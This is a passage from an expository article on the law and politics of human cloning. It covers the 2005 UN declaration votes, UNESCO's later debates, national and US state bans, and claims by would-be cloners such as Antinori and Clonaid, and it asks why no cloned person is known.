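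Italy's text called on states to prohibit attempts to create "human life" through cloning. Costa Rica's delegate later said that most of the language came from Belgium, but that Italy had made the "small but clever" change from "being" to "life". Many governments that do not regard an embryo as a human being would find it harder to deny that it is human life. But the text did not define "human life", and the Progress Educational Trust noted that each country could apply its own definition.

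### The votes of 2005

A working group met in February 2005 to finish the declaration. Its chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, wrote a compromise text and later withdrew it. Honduras then reintroduced the text as its own proposal. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) describes how the Sixth Committee handled the proposal on 18 February.

Belgium proposed three amendments. The first restored to the preamble a reference to Article 11 of the UNESCO declaration, which condemns reproductive cloning. The second would have deleted paragraph (a), which called for the protection of human life in the life sciences and which Belgium thought had little to do with cloning. The third would have rewritten paragraph (b) to call for a ban on reproductive cloning and, separately, on other forms of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity".

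| Date | Body | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Sixth Committee | Adjourn the debate for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Consider the Honduran text first | 69 | 39 | 39 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Restore the reference to Article 11 | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Delete paragraph (a) | 48 | 57 | 42 |
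| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Rewrite paragraph (b) | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Approve the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The vote on paragraph (b) was the closest of the day. Chile, Ecuador, Germany and Mexico had voted for Belgium's first amendment but abstained on this one, and their four votes would have carried it. The United States voted against all three amendments, including the one that mentioned reproductive cloning in the preamble.

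Germany supported the final text, but its delegate said that this was no day to celebrate, because the declaration had not won the votes of even half the UN's members (United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005)). The same was true in March, when 84 of the UN's 191 members voted in favour and 36 did not vote. Seven absent delegations later told the Secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour, which would have brought the total to 91, still less than half.

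### The meaning of "inasmuch as"

The bioethicist Katrien Devolder lists the declaration's six calls to member states, which concern the protection of human life, cloning, genetic engineering, the exploitation of women, national legislation, and attention to global problems such as AIDS and malaria. In paragraph (b), the General Assembly calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life.

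In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because". On that reading, states should ban all human cloning because all of it is incompatible with human dignity. The phrase can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the forms of cloning that are incompatible with dignity and life, and each government can decide which forms those are. The French and Spanish versions, which Arsanjani quotes, use "dans la mesure où" and "en la medida en que", and both fit the second reading better. China's delegate complained that the phrase was mistranslated in the Chinese version.

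The words "human life" are just as open to interpretation. South Korea's delegate objected that they mean different things in different states, cultures and religions. A government that does not count an early embryo as human life can allow research cloning under the second reading of "inasmuch as" without contradicting the declaration, but one that does count it has to reject research cloning on either reading.

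Delegates disagreed about what the text prohibited. The US delegate told the committee that it called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning without delay. Russia's delegate also voted for it, but because he believed it allowed states to develop research cloning under suitable laws. Britain and China voted against it because others might interpret it as a total ban. Jones Parry called it "an ambiguous declaration which may sow confusion", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

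The American interpretation spread further than the wording justified. The Washington Times (2005) reported that the Assembly had urged governments to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for stem cells, and quoted Bush as saying that the international community had "spoken clearly". Even the UN News Centre adopted this reading in *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered* (2008), which said that the Assembly had declared all cloning incompatible with human dignity.

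None of the six calls mentions reproductive cloning. If "inasmuch as" means "to the extent that", paragraph (b) would even let a government decide that reproductive cloning was compatible with human dignity. But Belgium had restored the preamble's reference to Article 11, which makes that interpretation hard to defend because Article 11 gives reproductive cloning as its example of a practice contrary to dignity. Belgium's one successful amendment therefore preserved the only point all the delegations had agreed on.

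The ambiguity has no direct legal consequences because the declaration is not binding. Belgium, Britain, China and Sweden said at once that they would not change their policies or did not consider themselves bound. Supporters wanted something stronger. Nigeria's delegate voted for the declaration "for lack of a better option" and asked the UN to draw up a convention against all human cloning within five years.

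### The states that changed sides

France and Germany brought the question to the UN together but finished on opposite sides. In early 2003, the German parliament instructed the government to change its position. Germany had the world's strictest laws on embryo research, a reaction to Nazi eugenics, and many members of parliament disliked seeing their government promote a treaty that seemed to tolerate research cloning. Germany kept asking for consensus but voted for the declaration in 2005. France banned both kinds of cloning in August 2004, but it co-sponsored the Belgian draft that autumn and voted against the declaration. Its delegate accepted that there was no worldwide consensus for a total ban and thought it best to separate the two issues.

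Spain changed its position twice. It co-sponsored the 2001 resolution on reproductive cloning and, in 2003, the total ban. By 2004 it had left Costa Rica's group, a move Arsanjani links to the arrival of a Socialist government that had slightly relaxed the limits on stem cell research. Spain abstained in the committee vote of February 2005 and voted against the declaration in March.

Nine other sponsors of the 2001 resolution came to oppose its narrow approach: Andorra, Haiti, Honduras, Italy, Nigeria, Portugal, San Marino, Sierra Leone and Uganda. In the debates of 2004, delegates from Italy, Nigeria and Uganda said there was no real difference between the two kinds of cloning, since both begin by creating an embryo. There was less movement in the other direction. Angola, Chile and Malawi withdrew as sponsors of Costa Rica's draft in 2004, though Chile still voted for the declaration.

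Some countries that banned research cloning still voted against the declaration. Norway banned both reproductive and research cloning and had supported Costa Rica's draft, but it voted no because its delegate saw no merit in a non-binding text that lacked consensus. Canada also banned both, and objected that the declaration went beyond cloning into reproductive rights. The Dutch delegate took the votes and abstentions as proof that the world was far from ready to ban research cloning. She was probably right, but fewer countries opposed such a ban than voted against the declaration or abstained.

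### UNESCO reopens the question

UNESCO returned to the subject in 2008, after a 2007 report from the United Nations University. Its International Bioethics Committee, made up of 36 independent experts, and its Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee, which represents 36 states, both took part. Langlois, who attended several of their meetings, describes how the experts' working group changed its mind.

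In September 2008, the group recommended a binding convention against reproductive cloning. Many participants at the next meeting doubted that governments had changed their positions enough to avoid repeating the General Assembly dispute. In June 2009, the group concluded that a convention would be premature and proposed more international dialogue. In October 2010, it again called for stronger rules, such as a convention or a moratorium. The US delegation was perplexed to see the idea return. Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked why those two countries thought a convention premature when they had considered one timely in 2001.

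In 2011, the working group's draft statement recommended binding rules on reproductive cloning and left research cloning to national law, much as Belgium had proposed in 2004. The expert committee did not adopt the draft. Some members wanted a vote, but the chairman refused because the committee had always worked by consensus. In September 2011, the states' committee asked UNESCO only to keep following developments.

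The chairman believed that consensus would always be impossible, because the dispute was really about the moral status of the early embryo. Langlois puts more weight on procedure. The committee treated consensus as unanimity, which gave every member a veto, and the public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. She recommends a looser definition of consensus, workshops where governments compare their laws, and voluntary national pledges like those states later made under the Paris climate agreement.

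Neither explanation fully accounts for what happened. By 2011, the agreement against reproductive cloning that the General Assembly had failed to use was no longer complete. The 2011 draft did not require states to agree about embryo research, but some experts still opposed it because they had come to doubt one of the usual arguments against reproductive cloning, that a clone would suffer from other people's belief that genes determine a person's life.

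Better procedure at UNESCO did not produce a treaty either. From 2014 its committees allowed more time for discussion and circulated papers in advance. In 2015, the experts listed a legally binding ban on reproductive cloning first among their recommended actions, and the states' committee, which had resisted the idea for years, called the draft recommendations "pertinent and timely". Langlois suggests that the new format may have helped. She also mentions the first successful cloning of human embryos for stem cells, in 2013, which may have made reproductive cloning look like a real possibility. But UNESCO did not begin drafting a convention, and the experts' work programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning. The official chronology of the General Assembly negotiations still ends with the vote of 8 March 2005.

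## National laws against cloning

There is no United Nations treaty on human cloning, so the binding law consists of national laws and one European protocol. The most important gap is the United States, where members of Congress first introduced a cloning bill in 1997 but Congress has never passed one.

### How many countries have a ban

The best-documented count dates from 2008, in a table attached to UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning*. The table lists national legislation and leaves out guidelines, patent rules, general guarantees of human dignity, and provisions that might amount to a ban but that no court or convention had confirmed as one. It relies on secondary sources for laws that could not be found or translated.

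Of the table's 57 entries, 51 list a ban on reproductive cloning. UNESCO also counts Bulgaria, Croatia, Moldova and Romania, which had ratified the Council of Europe's protocol, bringing the total to 55. Seven of these are doubtful. The bans listed for Argentina and Mexico were only local, Hong Kong is not a state, and the provisions quoted for Austria, Ecuador, Finland and Ireland do not mention cloning. Without these seven, the total is 48.

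Both totals are close to the figure in a 2007 United Nations University report, *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports that Brendan Tobin, a co-author of the report, said more than 50 nations had legislated against creating human clones. The report recommended a binding worldwide ban that would let states permit strictly controlled research cloning. Tobin warned that without such a ban, the International Court of Justice might find reproductive cloning lawful in some countries. He thought it "just a matter of time" before clones were born, and said that governments that failed to agree on a ban would have to protect clones from discrimination.

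More countries have banned cloning since then. In *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) collected rules on genome editing, and their extracts include cloning bans in Burundi, Nigeria, Uruguay and Zambia that are not in the 2008 table. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and North Macedonia have joined the protocol. These seven countries bring the total to 62, or 55 without the doubtful cases, assuming no country has dropped its ban.

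That is roughly 30% of the UN's members, but the true number could be higher. Baylis and colleagues were not looking for cloning laws, and UNESCO's table is inconsistent. It includes a ministerial decree from Egypt but omits the Chinese ministerial regulations against reproductive cloning that Pattinson and Caulfield had listed in 2004. But some bans were temporary. Russia's five-year moratorium ran out in 2007, and the government had not renewed it when UNESCO compiled the table. Israel's ban was due to expire in 2009.

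### Who has joined the European protocol

The protocol came into force in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows 24 ratifications by November 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* listed the same 24 parties in August 2026. Turkey was the last to ratify, in 2017. Turkey and Spain are the only parties with more than 20 million people.

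Nine states have signed the treaty but not ratified it: Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, San Marino, Sweden and Ukraine. Germany, Britain and Russia never signed. Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States, which do not belong to the Council of Europe, could also have joined the treaty, but none did.

Some states did not join the protocol for reasons that had little to do with cloning. Only signatories of the parent convention may sign the protocol, and the convention also regulates matters such as consent to treatment and organ removal. In 1998 Britain was still consulting on the convention. The journalist Jeremy Laurance reported that a health department spokeswoman welcomed the protocol and said British law already prohibited reproductive cloning, a view the High Court rejected three years later. However, the parent convention cannot be the only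 obstacle, because seven of its 31 parties, including France and Denmark, have not ratified the protocol.

Membership in the protocol is also a poor guide to a country's own law. France and Germany are not parties but have criminal bans. Cyprus is a party but had no specific law on reproductive cloning in 2008, and UNESCO counted its ratification of the protocol as a ban.

### Six statutes compared

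The following table describes six national laws as UNESCO quoted or summarised them in September 2008.

| Country and year | Forbidden act | Maximum penalty | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1990 | Causing an embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus, or a living or dead person | 5 years in prison or a fine | Forbidden |
| Japan, 2000 | Transferring an embryo cloned from a body cell to the womb of a woman or an animal | 10 years, 10 million yen, or both | Allowed under ministry guidelines |
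| Australia, 2002, amended 2006 | Placing a cloned embryo in the body of a person or an animal | 15 years | Allowed under licence |
| Canada, 2004 | Creating a human clone by any technique | 10 years and 500,000 Canadian dollars | Forbidden |
| France, 2004 | Attempting to bring about the birth of a person genetically identical to another, living or dead | 30 years and 7.5 million euros | Forbidden |
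| South Korea, 2005 | Implanting an embryo cloned from a body cell, keeping it in a womb, or giving birth to the clone | 10 years | Not covered by this offence |

France's penalty is exceptionally severe because its law treats reproductive cloning as a "crime against the human species". At the other extreme, Norway's maximum sentence was three months.

Germany's law predates the news about Dolly by more than six years. It names no technique, so nuclear transfer did not make it obsolete. But it refers to "the same genetic information" without the word "nuclear", so it may contain the mitochondrial loophole that the European protocol avoids.

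The Japanese, Australian and South Korean laws prohibit placing a cloned embryo in a womb. South Korea's also prohibits giving birth to a clone or helping someone do so. Canada's applies earlier, when someone creates the embryo. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* quotes the Canadian law as also forbidding putting a clone into an animal or an "artificial device". That would include an artificial womb.

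Most laws are vaguer than these six. Few of the provisions in UNESCO's table mention nuclear transfer, although Langlois writes that national laws mostly refer to it and therefore miss newer techniques. Brazil, Iceland and Lithuania simply forbid cloning. Such a ban could cover techniques not yet invented, but it leaves the courts to decide what "cloning" means. Georgia bans cloning "through the use of genetic engineering", which may not cover nuclear transfer, because nuclear transfer moves a nucleus without necessarily altering any genes.

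UNESCO's entry for France says that a five-year exception allowed research cloning. This is misleading, because the conditions the entry describes concern embryos left over from fertility treatment. Pattinson and Caulfield list France among the countries that ban creating cloned embryos, as does the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*.

Australia and South Korea outlawed reproductive cloning without first settling the argument about research, and they kept those bans when their research rules changed. Australia's 2002 Act prohibited cloning embryos for either reproduction or research. In December 2006, its parliament allowed licensed scientists to create cloned embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but implanting one remained a crime. South Korea suspended stem cell research in 2005 after Hwang Woo Suk's team falsely claimed to have obtained stem cells from cloned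 embryos, and allowed it again in March 2007.

### The deadlock in Congress

The US Congress never separated the two questions in this way. Representative Vernon Ehlers introduced the first bill in March 1997, within days of the news about Dolly. It would have imposed a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for using a body cell to produce a human clone. Most later bills followed one of two models. Republicans usually wanted to ban creating a cloned embryo for any purpose, while Democrats usually wanted to ban implanting one. Either kind of law would have prohibited cloning a child.

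The broader ban came closest to passing. In July 2001, the House of Representatives approved Dave Weldon's bill by 265 votes to 162, with 63 Democrats in favour and 19 Republicans against. The bill would also have prohibited imports of any product derived from a cloned embryo, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), so American patients could not have received a treatment made from one by foreign doctors. The Senate never voted on the companion bill, and it did not act when the House passed Weldon's bill again in 2003.

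Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed the narrower ban in 1998. Her bill set a fine of $1 million for implanting a cloned embryo, protected research cloning and would have expired after ten years. Other Democrats introduced similar bills without the expiry date, but only Diana DeGette's reached a vote, and the House rejected it 213 to 204 in 2007.

Attempts at compromise also failed. In 2001, James Greenwood proposed to prohibit reproductive cloning for ten years and let registered researchers clone embryos. Brian Kerns proposed to prohibit cloning "with the intent of implanting" the result. Kerns's bill would have avoided the objection that a ban on implantation requires every cloned embryo to be destroyed, but prosecutors would have had to prove that a scientist intended to implant the embryo.

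Public opinion may partly explain why neither side accepted half of what it wanted. The Genetics and Public Policy Center's *Cloning* reports that a majority of Americans consistently opposed reproductive cloning but had less settled opinions about research cloning. A bill against all cloning could therefore attract votes from people who cared mainly about preventing the birth of cloned children. If Congress had banned reproductive cloning separately, opponents of embryo research would have had to pass a ban on research cloning without those votes.

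### Federal funding and the Food and Drug Administration

Congress has had more success restricting public funding. Since 1996, it has attached a condition called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment to annual spending laws. The text that Baylis and colleagues reproduce forbids spending the money on creating human embryos for research, or on research that destroys them. Its definition of an embryo includes one produced by cloning. In 1997, President Clinton also told federal agencies not to fund the cloning of human beings.

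In 2001, George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Barack Obama relaxed the limit in 2009, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, still excluded cells from cloned embryos. A future president could reverse that exclusion, because Dickey-Wicker covers work on the embryos but not on cells that private laboratories have already taken from them. The funding rules also do not prevent anyone from cloning a child with private money.

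The Food and Drug Administration says it already has the power to block human cloning. In October 1998, it wrote to the boards that review human research at universities and hospitals. It said that anyone who wanted to use cloning to create a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". According to The New Atlantis, the agency took no further action.

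The claim is open to doubt because the agency regulates products such as drugs and biological products, and a court would have to accept that a cloned embryo is one of them. The agency had also done nothing about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) after the first births, although IVF raised unresolved safety questions too. The letter's only objections concern the risks, so they would no longer apply if cloning became safe.

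Congress has since given the claim some indirect support. Another condition in its spending laws prevents the agency from acknowledging applications to test a drug or biological product in research that involves creating or modifying a human embryo to have a heritable genetic change. The condition would have little purpose if such research didn't need the agency's approval. However, it does not mention cloning and probably would not cover a clone with unmodified genes.

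A federal statute would remove the doubt about the agency's powers, but someone might challenge it as a violation of reproductive freedom. In 1990, a federal court in Illinois held that the Constitution protects a patient's choice to use IVF, and a patient who wanted a clone could ask for the same protection. An article in *The New Atlantis* answers that the law already restricts incest, which also endangers children and confuses family relationships. The challenge relied partly on *Roe v. Wade*, so it has been weaker since the Supreme Court overruled that decision in 2022.

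### State laws

The New Atlantis counted 17 U.S. states with cloning bans around 2015. Arizona, Arkansas, Michigan, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia banned all human cloning. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, Montana, New Jersey and Rhode Island banned only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no law on the subject.

UNESCO had listed 13 states in 2008, and new laws explain only part of the difference. UNESCO included Indiana, for example, while The New Atlantis mentions it only as a state that bans public funding for cloning research. Some laws are also hard to interpret. UNESCO classed Virginia as banning research cloning because the state's law does not define "human being". A 1973 Minnesota law appears to forbid experiments that destroy cloned embryos, but scientists there do not read it that way.

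State rules on funding and egg payments also affect cloning research. In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, including research cloning, but the state forbids paying women more than their direct expenses for research eggs. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon had paid up to $5,000 for the eggs it used to clone embryos in 2013, so publicly funded laboratories in California could not use the resulting stem cells. Oregon had no law restricting, permitting or funding human cloning.

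### Why cloning attracted more bans than genome editing

In 2024, the law professor Kerry Macintosh compared American attitudes to reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing. She argues that people opposed cloning partly because it is asexual and partly because they wrongly thought of it as copying a person. Neither objection applies to editing. Cloning also became part of the dispute over destroying embryos for stem cells. Editing avoided that dispute because scientists had already learned to make and edit similar cells without embryos.

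Macintosh therefore expects legislatures to target techniques that destroy many embryos next. One such technique treats mitochondrial disease and uses up two fertilised eggs to make one. Another would let couples create hundreds of embryos from body cells and discard most of them. She predicts that legislators would not ban gene editing to correct serious single-gene diseases if Congress let the Food and Drug Administration consider it.

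The link between cloning and embryo research helps explain why seven states banned all cloning, but it also prevented Congress from banning any. Macintosh recognises that lawmakers have not needed a ban on editing partly because of the spending condition on the Food and Drug Administration. But Congress has to keep renewing that condition, and Baylis and colleagues classify heritable editing in the United States as prohibited because of it. Congress has acted more directly against editing than against reproductive cloning.

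Her explanation fits Canada less well. The Assisted Human Reproduction Act 2004 prohibits cloning and heritable genome editing in the same subsection, with the same maximum penalty. Paragraph (a) forbids creating a human clone, and paragraph (f) forbids altering the genome of a cell or embryo so that descendants can inherit the change. Parliament banned such editing years before CRISPR made it practical, even though an edited child would have two genetic parents and would not be a copy.

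Macintosh's explanation could still apply to laws passed in response to a particular alarm. The Canadian Act was a general code for assisted reproduction, which also banned payment for sperm, eggs and embryos, so its drafters could add editing to a longer list of bans without waiting for a public campaign against it. The Council of Europe similarly prohibited heritable changes to the genome in its 1997 convention, and governments added the protocol on cloning the following year, after Dolly. Japan fits Macintosh's account better. Its parliament passed a law specifically against cloning and related techniques in 2000 but did not make it a crime to implant an edited embryo until 2026.

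## Whether the bans are observed, and why

The bans on reproductive cloning appear to be observed, since nobody has verified the birth of a cloned person. But between 1998 and 2009, several people announced that they were about to clone a child or had already done so. If any of them did clone a child, they either broke a ban or worked somewhere that had none.

### The people who claimed to be cloning

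Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had worked on fertility research since the early 1970s, was among the first to announce plans to clone a person. In January 1998, he said that he had doctors ready to do it before Congress could ban it and that four couples had volunteered, but he would not name the doctors or the couples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone*. He promised a clone within 18 months, but the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Warns Against Human Cloning Attempt* reported that he had no medical degree, no laboratory backing and little money. In 2001, he promised three pregnancies before the end of the year. Scientific American's *Reproductive Cloning* reported that he had attracted a skilled scientist from China but seemed to lack the other resources he needed. As far as Greely could tell, Seed never acted on his plans.

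Severino Antinori looked more capable. He ran a fertility clinic in Rome and had helped a woman in her sixties have a child. In August 2001, Panayiotis Zavos, an American reproductive physiologist, said that he and Antinori would use cloning to help couples in which the man had no viable sperm. Scientific American considered the plan credible because both men had the expertise and access to patients.

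*Antinori Clones a Claim* (Shanks, 2009) lists Antinori's later statements, which are inconsistent. In April 2002, he said that one woman was pregnant with a clone, and later that three were. According to the Progress Educational Trust, he made the second claim on an Italian chat show and added that he was not involved in the pregnancies. In June he claimed five pregnancies. In December he said that the first clone would be born in Belgrade the next month, and in July 2003 that a medical journal would shortly publish his photograph of a five-month-old cloned fetus. His former partner said that Antinori had no clones, no laboratory and no doctors to help him. In 2004 Antinori claimed three births but would not say where or when they had happened.

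Antinori was still making the claim five years later. AFP's *Italian doctor says he has cloned three babies* (2009) reports his claim that the children were two boys and a girl, aged nine and living in eastern Europe. He gave no proof, citing the families' privacy. Children who were nine in March 2009 were born by early 2000, but in January 2001 he was still predicting his first clone "within the next year or so".

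Clonaid made the most famous claim to have cloned a human. On 27 December 2002, its scientific director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, announced that a woman had given birth the day before to her own clone, a girl nicknamed Eve. The company promised proof by 5 January and chose Michael Guillen, a former science editor at ABC News, to arrange a DNA test. The test is simple, because a clone's nuclear DNA should match the donor's throughout, while an ordinary child gets half from each parent. Guillen planned to have the laboratories test samples from the mother, the baby, other relatives and some strangers without knowing which was which.

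Clonaid never gave Guillen's team access to the family. It said the parents had grown wary because a lawyer in Florida wanted a court to give the baby a guardian, and a test might help his case. Guillen gave up on 6 January and said the announcement might be a hoax. The Los Angeles Times' *Claim of Cloned Baby Appears to Be a Hoax* (2003) noted that the company had not shown that a child existed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Clone Is Born, Company Claims*, Boisselier said that ten women had received cloned embryos, five had miscarried within three weeks, and the other five pregnancies had produced Eve or were continuing. These figures were hard to believe, because no fertility clinic did so well with ordinary embryos. By 2004 Clonaid was claiming 14 clones but had not let outsiders test any of them.

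Zavos offered more evidence than the others. In April 2009, he said he had cloned 14 human embryos and transferred 11 to four women, none of whom had a viable pregnancy. His colleague Karl Illmensee did the cloning, and Peter Williams, a documentary maker, filmed it and vouched for it. Connor (2009), in *Fertility expert*, says the work was done in a secret laboratory, probably in a Middle Eastern country without a ban. The patients came from Britain, the United States and the Middle East.

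A film of someone injecting a cell into an egg and placing the resulting embryo in a woman can't show that the embryo was a clone, because an egg that has kept its own chromosomes can start to divide without any donor cell. Only a genetic test would show whether it was a clone, and Zavos had published neither a test nor a paper. Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *experts comment on the latest attempt by Dr Panayiotis Zavos* were sceptical for this reason.

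If his account is true, the failure is unsurprising. In animals, about 1% to 3% of cloned embryos lead to a birth, and at that rate 11 transfers would have had a 10% to 30% chance of producing even one child. His account, if true, would also mean that Greely was wrong to think nobody had ever transferred a cloned human embryo. But the transfers broke no ban if the laboratory really was in a country without one.

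### How Hwang Woo-suk was caught

Unlike these four claimants, Hwang Woo-suk published work that other scientists could check, which is how he was found out. In March 2004, his team in South Korea reported in *Science* that they had cloned human embryos and derived stem cells from them. In 2005, they reported 11 more stem cell lines from only 185 eggs.

A former member of the team contacted a Korean television programme, whose reporters began to ask for proof. Biologists on a web forum noticed that photographs of supposedly different cell lines were duplicates. A Seoul National University committee had laboratories compare the cells' DNA with that of the patients who had supposedly donated the nuclei. None of the 2005 lines matched. The committee also concluded that the cells in the 2004 paper had probably come from an egg that started dividing by itself. *Science* retracted both papers in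 January 2006.

The journal's reviewers noticed none of this. It came to light because an informant came forward and other people could examine the published images and test the cells. Clonaid and Antinori supplied no images or samples, so scientists who disbelieved them had no evidence to check. Nobody can rule out that a cloned child exists whose parents have kept quiet, because unless someone compared the child's DNA with the donor's, the child would just seem to look very much like a relative.

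### What has been possible, and since when

Most of the claims came too early to be plausible. In January 2003, experienced researchers at Advanced Cell Technology had not managed to grow a cloned human embryo beyond eight cells. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group used more than 15,000 eggs in its work on cloning monkey embryos, and obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2007. It did the same with human embryos in 2013, and success with cells from adults took another year. The bans on reproductive cloning therefore had very little to prevent before 2013.

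An embryo that yields stem cells is still far from becoming a baby. The table below shows how often cloned embryos have led to live births in recent animal work. The pig figures come from *Factors Influencing the Production Efficiency of Cloned Pigs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the dog figures from three sets of transfers in *Live births from urine derived cells*. The monkey figures come from *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and Greely.

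| Animal | Embryos transferred | Born | Births per 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs, 2021 to 2025 | 367,701 | 7,781, including stillborn | 2.1 |
| Dogs | 608 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Long-tailed macaques, first clones | About 80 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Long-tailed macaques, gene-edited donor | 325 | About 5 | 1.5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method | 484 | 1, which died within a day | 0.2 |
| Rhesus monkeys, placenta from another embryo | 11 | 1, alive after two years | 9.1 |

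The last two rows describe the newest primate work. Liao and colleagues first transferred 484 cloned rhesus embryos to 96 surrogates. Most of the fetuses died around day 40 of pregnancy, and the placentas that lasted to term were overgrown and calcified. The team traced part of the problem to missing chemical marks that normally silence one parent's copy of certain genes. They then replaced the inner cells of ordinary embryos, which form the body, with inner cells from cloned embryos. The ordinary embryos' outer cells formed a healthier placenta. The success rate looks much better than it was because it counts only the 11 embryos transferred, and the team had to make 113 cloned embryos to get them.

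If human cloning succeeded as often as cloning the gene-edited macaque did, each birth would take about 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers. At the success rate of the first rhesus cloning, one birth would take 96 women, and the baby would die. The newer method would also use up an ordinary embryo for every clone, which would revive the dispute over destroying embryos.

Cloned animals can also die at or soon after birth. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports an older set of experiments in which 318 cloned piglets were born. Of these, 75 were stillborn, 100 died soon afterwards, and only 97 were clinically healthy. But Novak and colleagues find that cloned domestic animals that survive the period around birth have a normal life expectancy, and that no abnormality occurs only in clones. The technique is also improving. Zhao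 and colleagues' success rate with unmodified pigs rose from 1.7% in 2022 to 2.4% in 2025.

### Greely's puzzle

In February 2020, Greely pointed out that cloned human embryos had been possible for nearly seven years and cloned monkeys for two. Many countries had never banned reproductive cloning. Yet nobody was announcing an attempt, although people had eagerly done so when human cloning was out of reach. There were still obvious candidates: parents who had lost a child, ambitious scientists who expected history to vindicate them, and egocentric billionaires, some of whom were openly pursuing immortality.

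The nearest thing to an announcement since then concerns R3 Bio, an American start-up that says it is developing non-sentient animal "organ sacks" to replace animal testing. On 30 March 2026, MIT Technology Review published an article headlined "Inside the stealthy startup that pitched brainless human clones". According to Silicon Canals, the article cited a 2023 letter, signed by the company's founder, John Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning". R3 Bio called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false". In a statement reproduced in Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026), it added that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates. Even the alleged plan was meant for customers who want spare bodies, not cloned children.

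### Five explanations

The bans are one possible reason nobody is known to have cloned a child. Scientists and doctors may also fear for their careers, or for the child. Perhaps hardly anyone wants a clone, or people who might have wanted one can get what they need in another way. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Countries without a ban | Animal and pet cloning | Years after 2013 |
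|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Attempts move there | Continues where it is legal | Attempts increase where there is no ban |
| Professional sanction | Only outsiders try | Continues, because it is respectable | Those with the skill still hold back |
| Danger to the child | No attempts until cloning is safer | Continues, because owners accept the losses | Interest grows as success rates rise |
| Weak demand | Few attempts | Depends on what owners want | Little change |
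| Better substitutes | Few attempts | Continues if only a copy will do | Interest falls as substitutes improve |

The best evidence for the effect of law comes from Nitro, West Virginia. Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former state legislator, wanted to clone his son Andrew, who had died in 1999 at ten months old. Deseret News reported that Hunt told a local newspaper he had spent less than $500,000 renting and equipping a laboratory for Boisselier in a former high school. Staff there tested whether the boy's DNA was usable and experimented with cow eggs. Then agents from the Food and Drug Administration arrived, and a federal grand jury began investigating the agency's jurisdiction. Hunt promised that no human cloning would take place until the question was settled. According to WWRN's *Lawyer severs ties with cloning group*, Boisselier then said on television that a cloned baby was six weeks away,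 the agency asked Hunt whether he had misled it, and he closed the laboratory.

No cloning ban applied in Nitro. Congress had not passed one, and West Virginia does not appear among the states with one. An agency whose authority was doubtful stopped the project by frightening the man who was paying for it, but it did not stop Boisselier. The law did affect where people said they were cloning. California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning* reported that Boisselier was soon working from the Bahamas. Zavos also seems to have chosen a country without a ban, and Antinori placed his supposed pregnancies in the former Soviet Union and "one Islamic country".

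But nobody is known to have set up in one of these countries since 2013, which suggests that law is not the main obstacle. Part of the reason may be that cloners could still face prosecution in a country without a cloning statute. Greely thinks that many governments would find some other way to treat cloning as illegal, though he adds that others have more pressing concerns. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for illegal medical practice after he edited the genes of embryos.

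Professional sanction works across borders, since a scientist who cloned a child in the Bahamas would still need colleagues, journals and funding elsewhere. Italy's Medical Association considered disciplining Antinori when he announced the first pregnancy in April 2002, according to Dawn's *Human cloning pregnancy revealed* (2002). In 2004, fertility scientists asked the British media not to publicise Zavos unless he produced evidence. The threat of sanction explains well who made the claims, since Seed and Boisselier had no standing in reproductive medicine, and Antinori and Zavos already had reputations as renegades. Mitalipov could clone human embryos and worked in Oregon, where neither state nor federal law forbade him to transfer one, but he never tried. However, there is no sign that he ever wanted to, so we can't credit the threat of sanction with stopping him.

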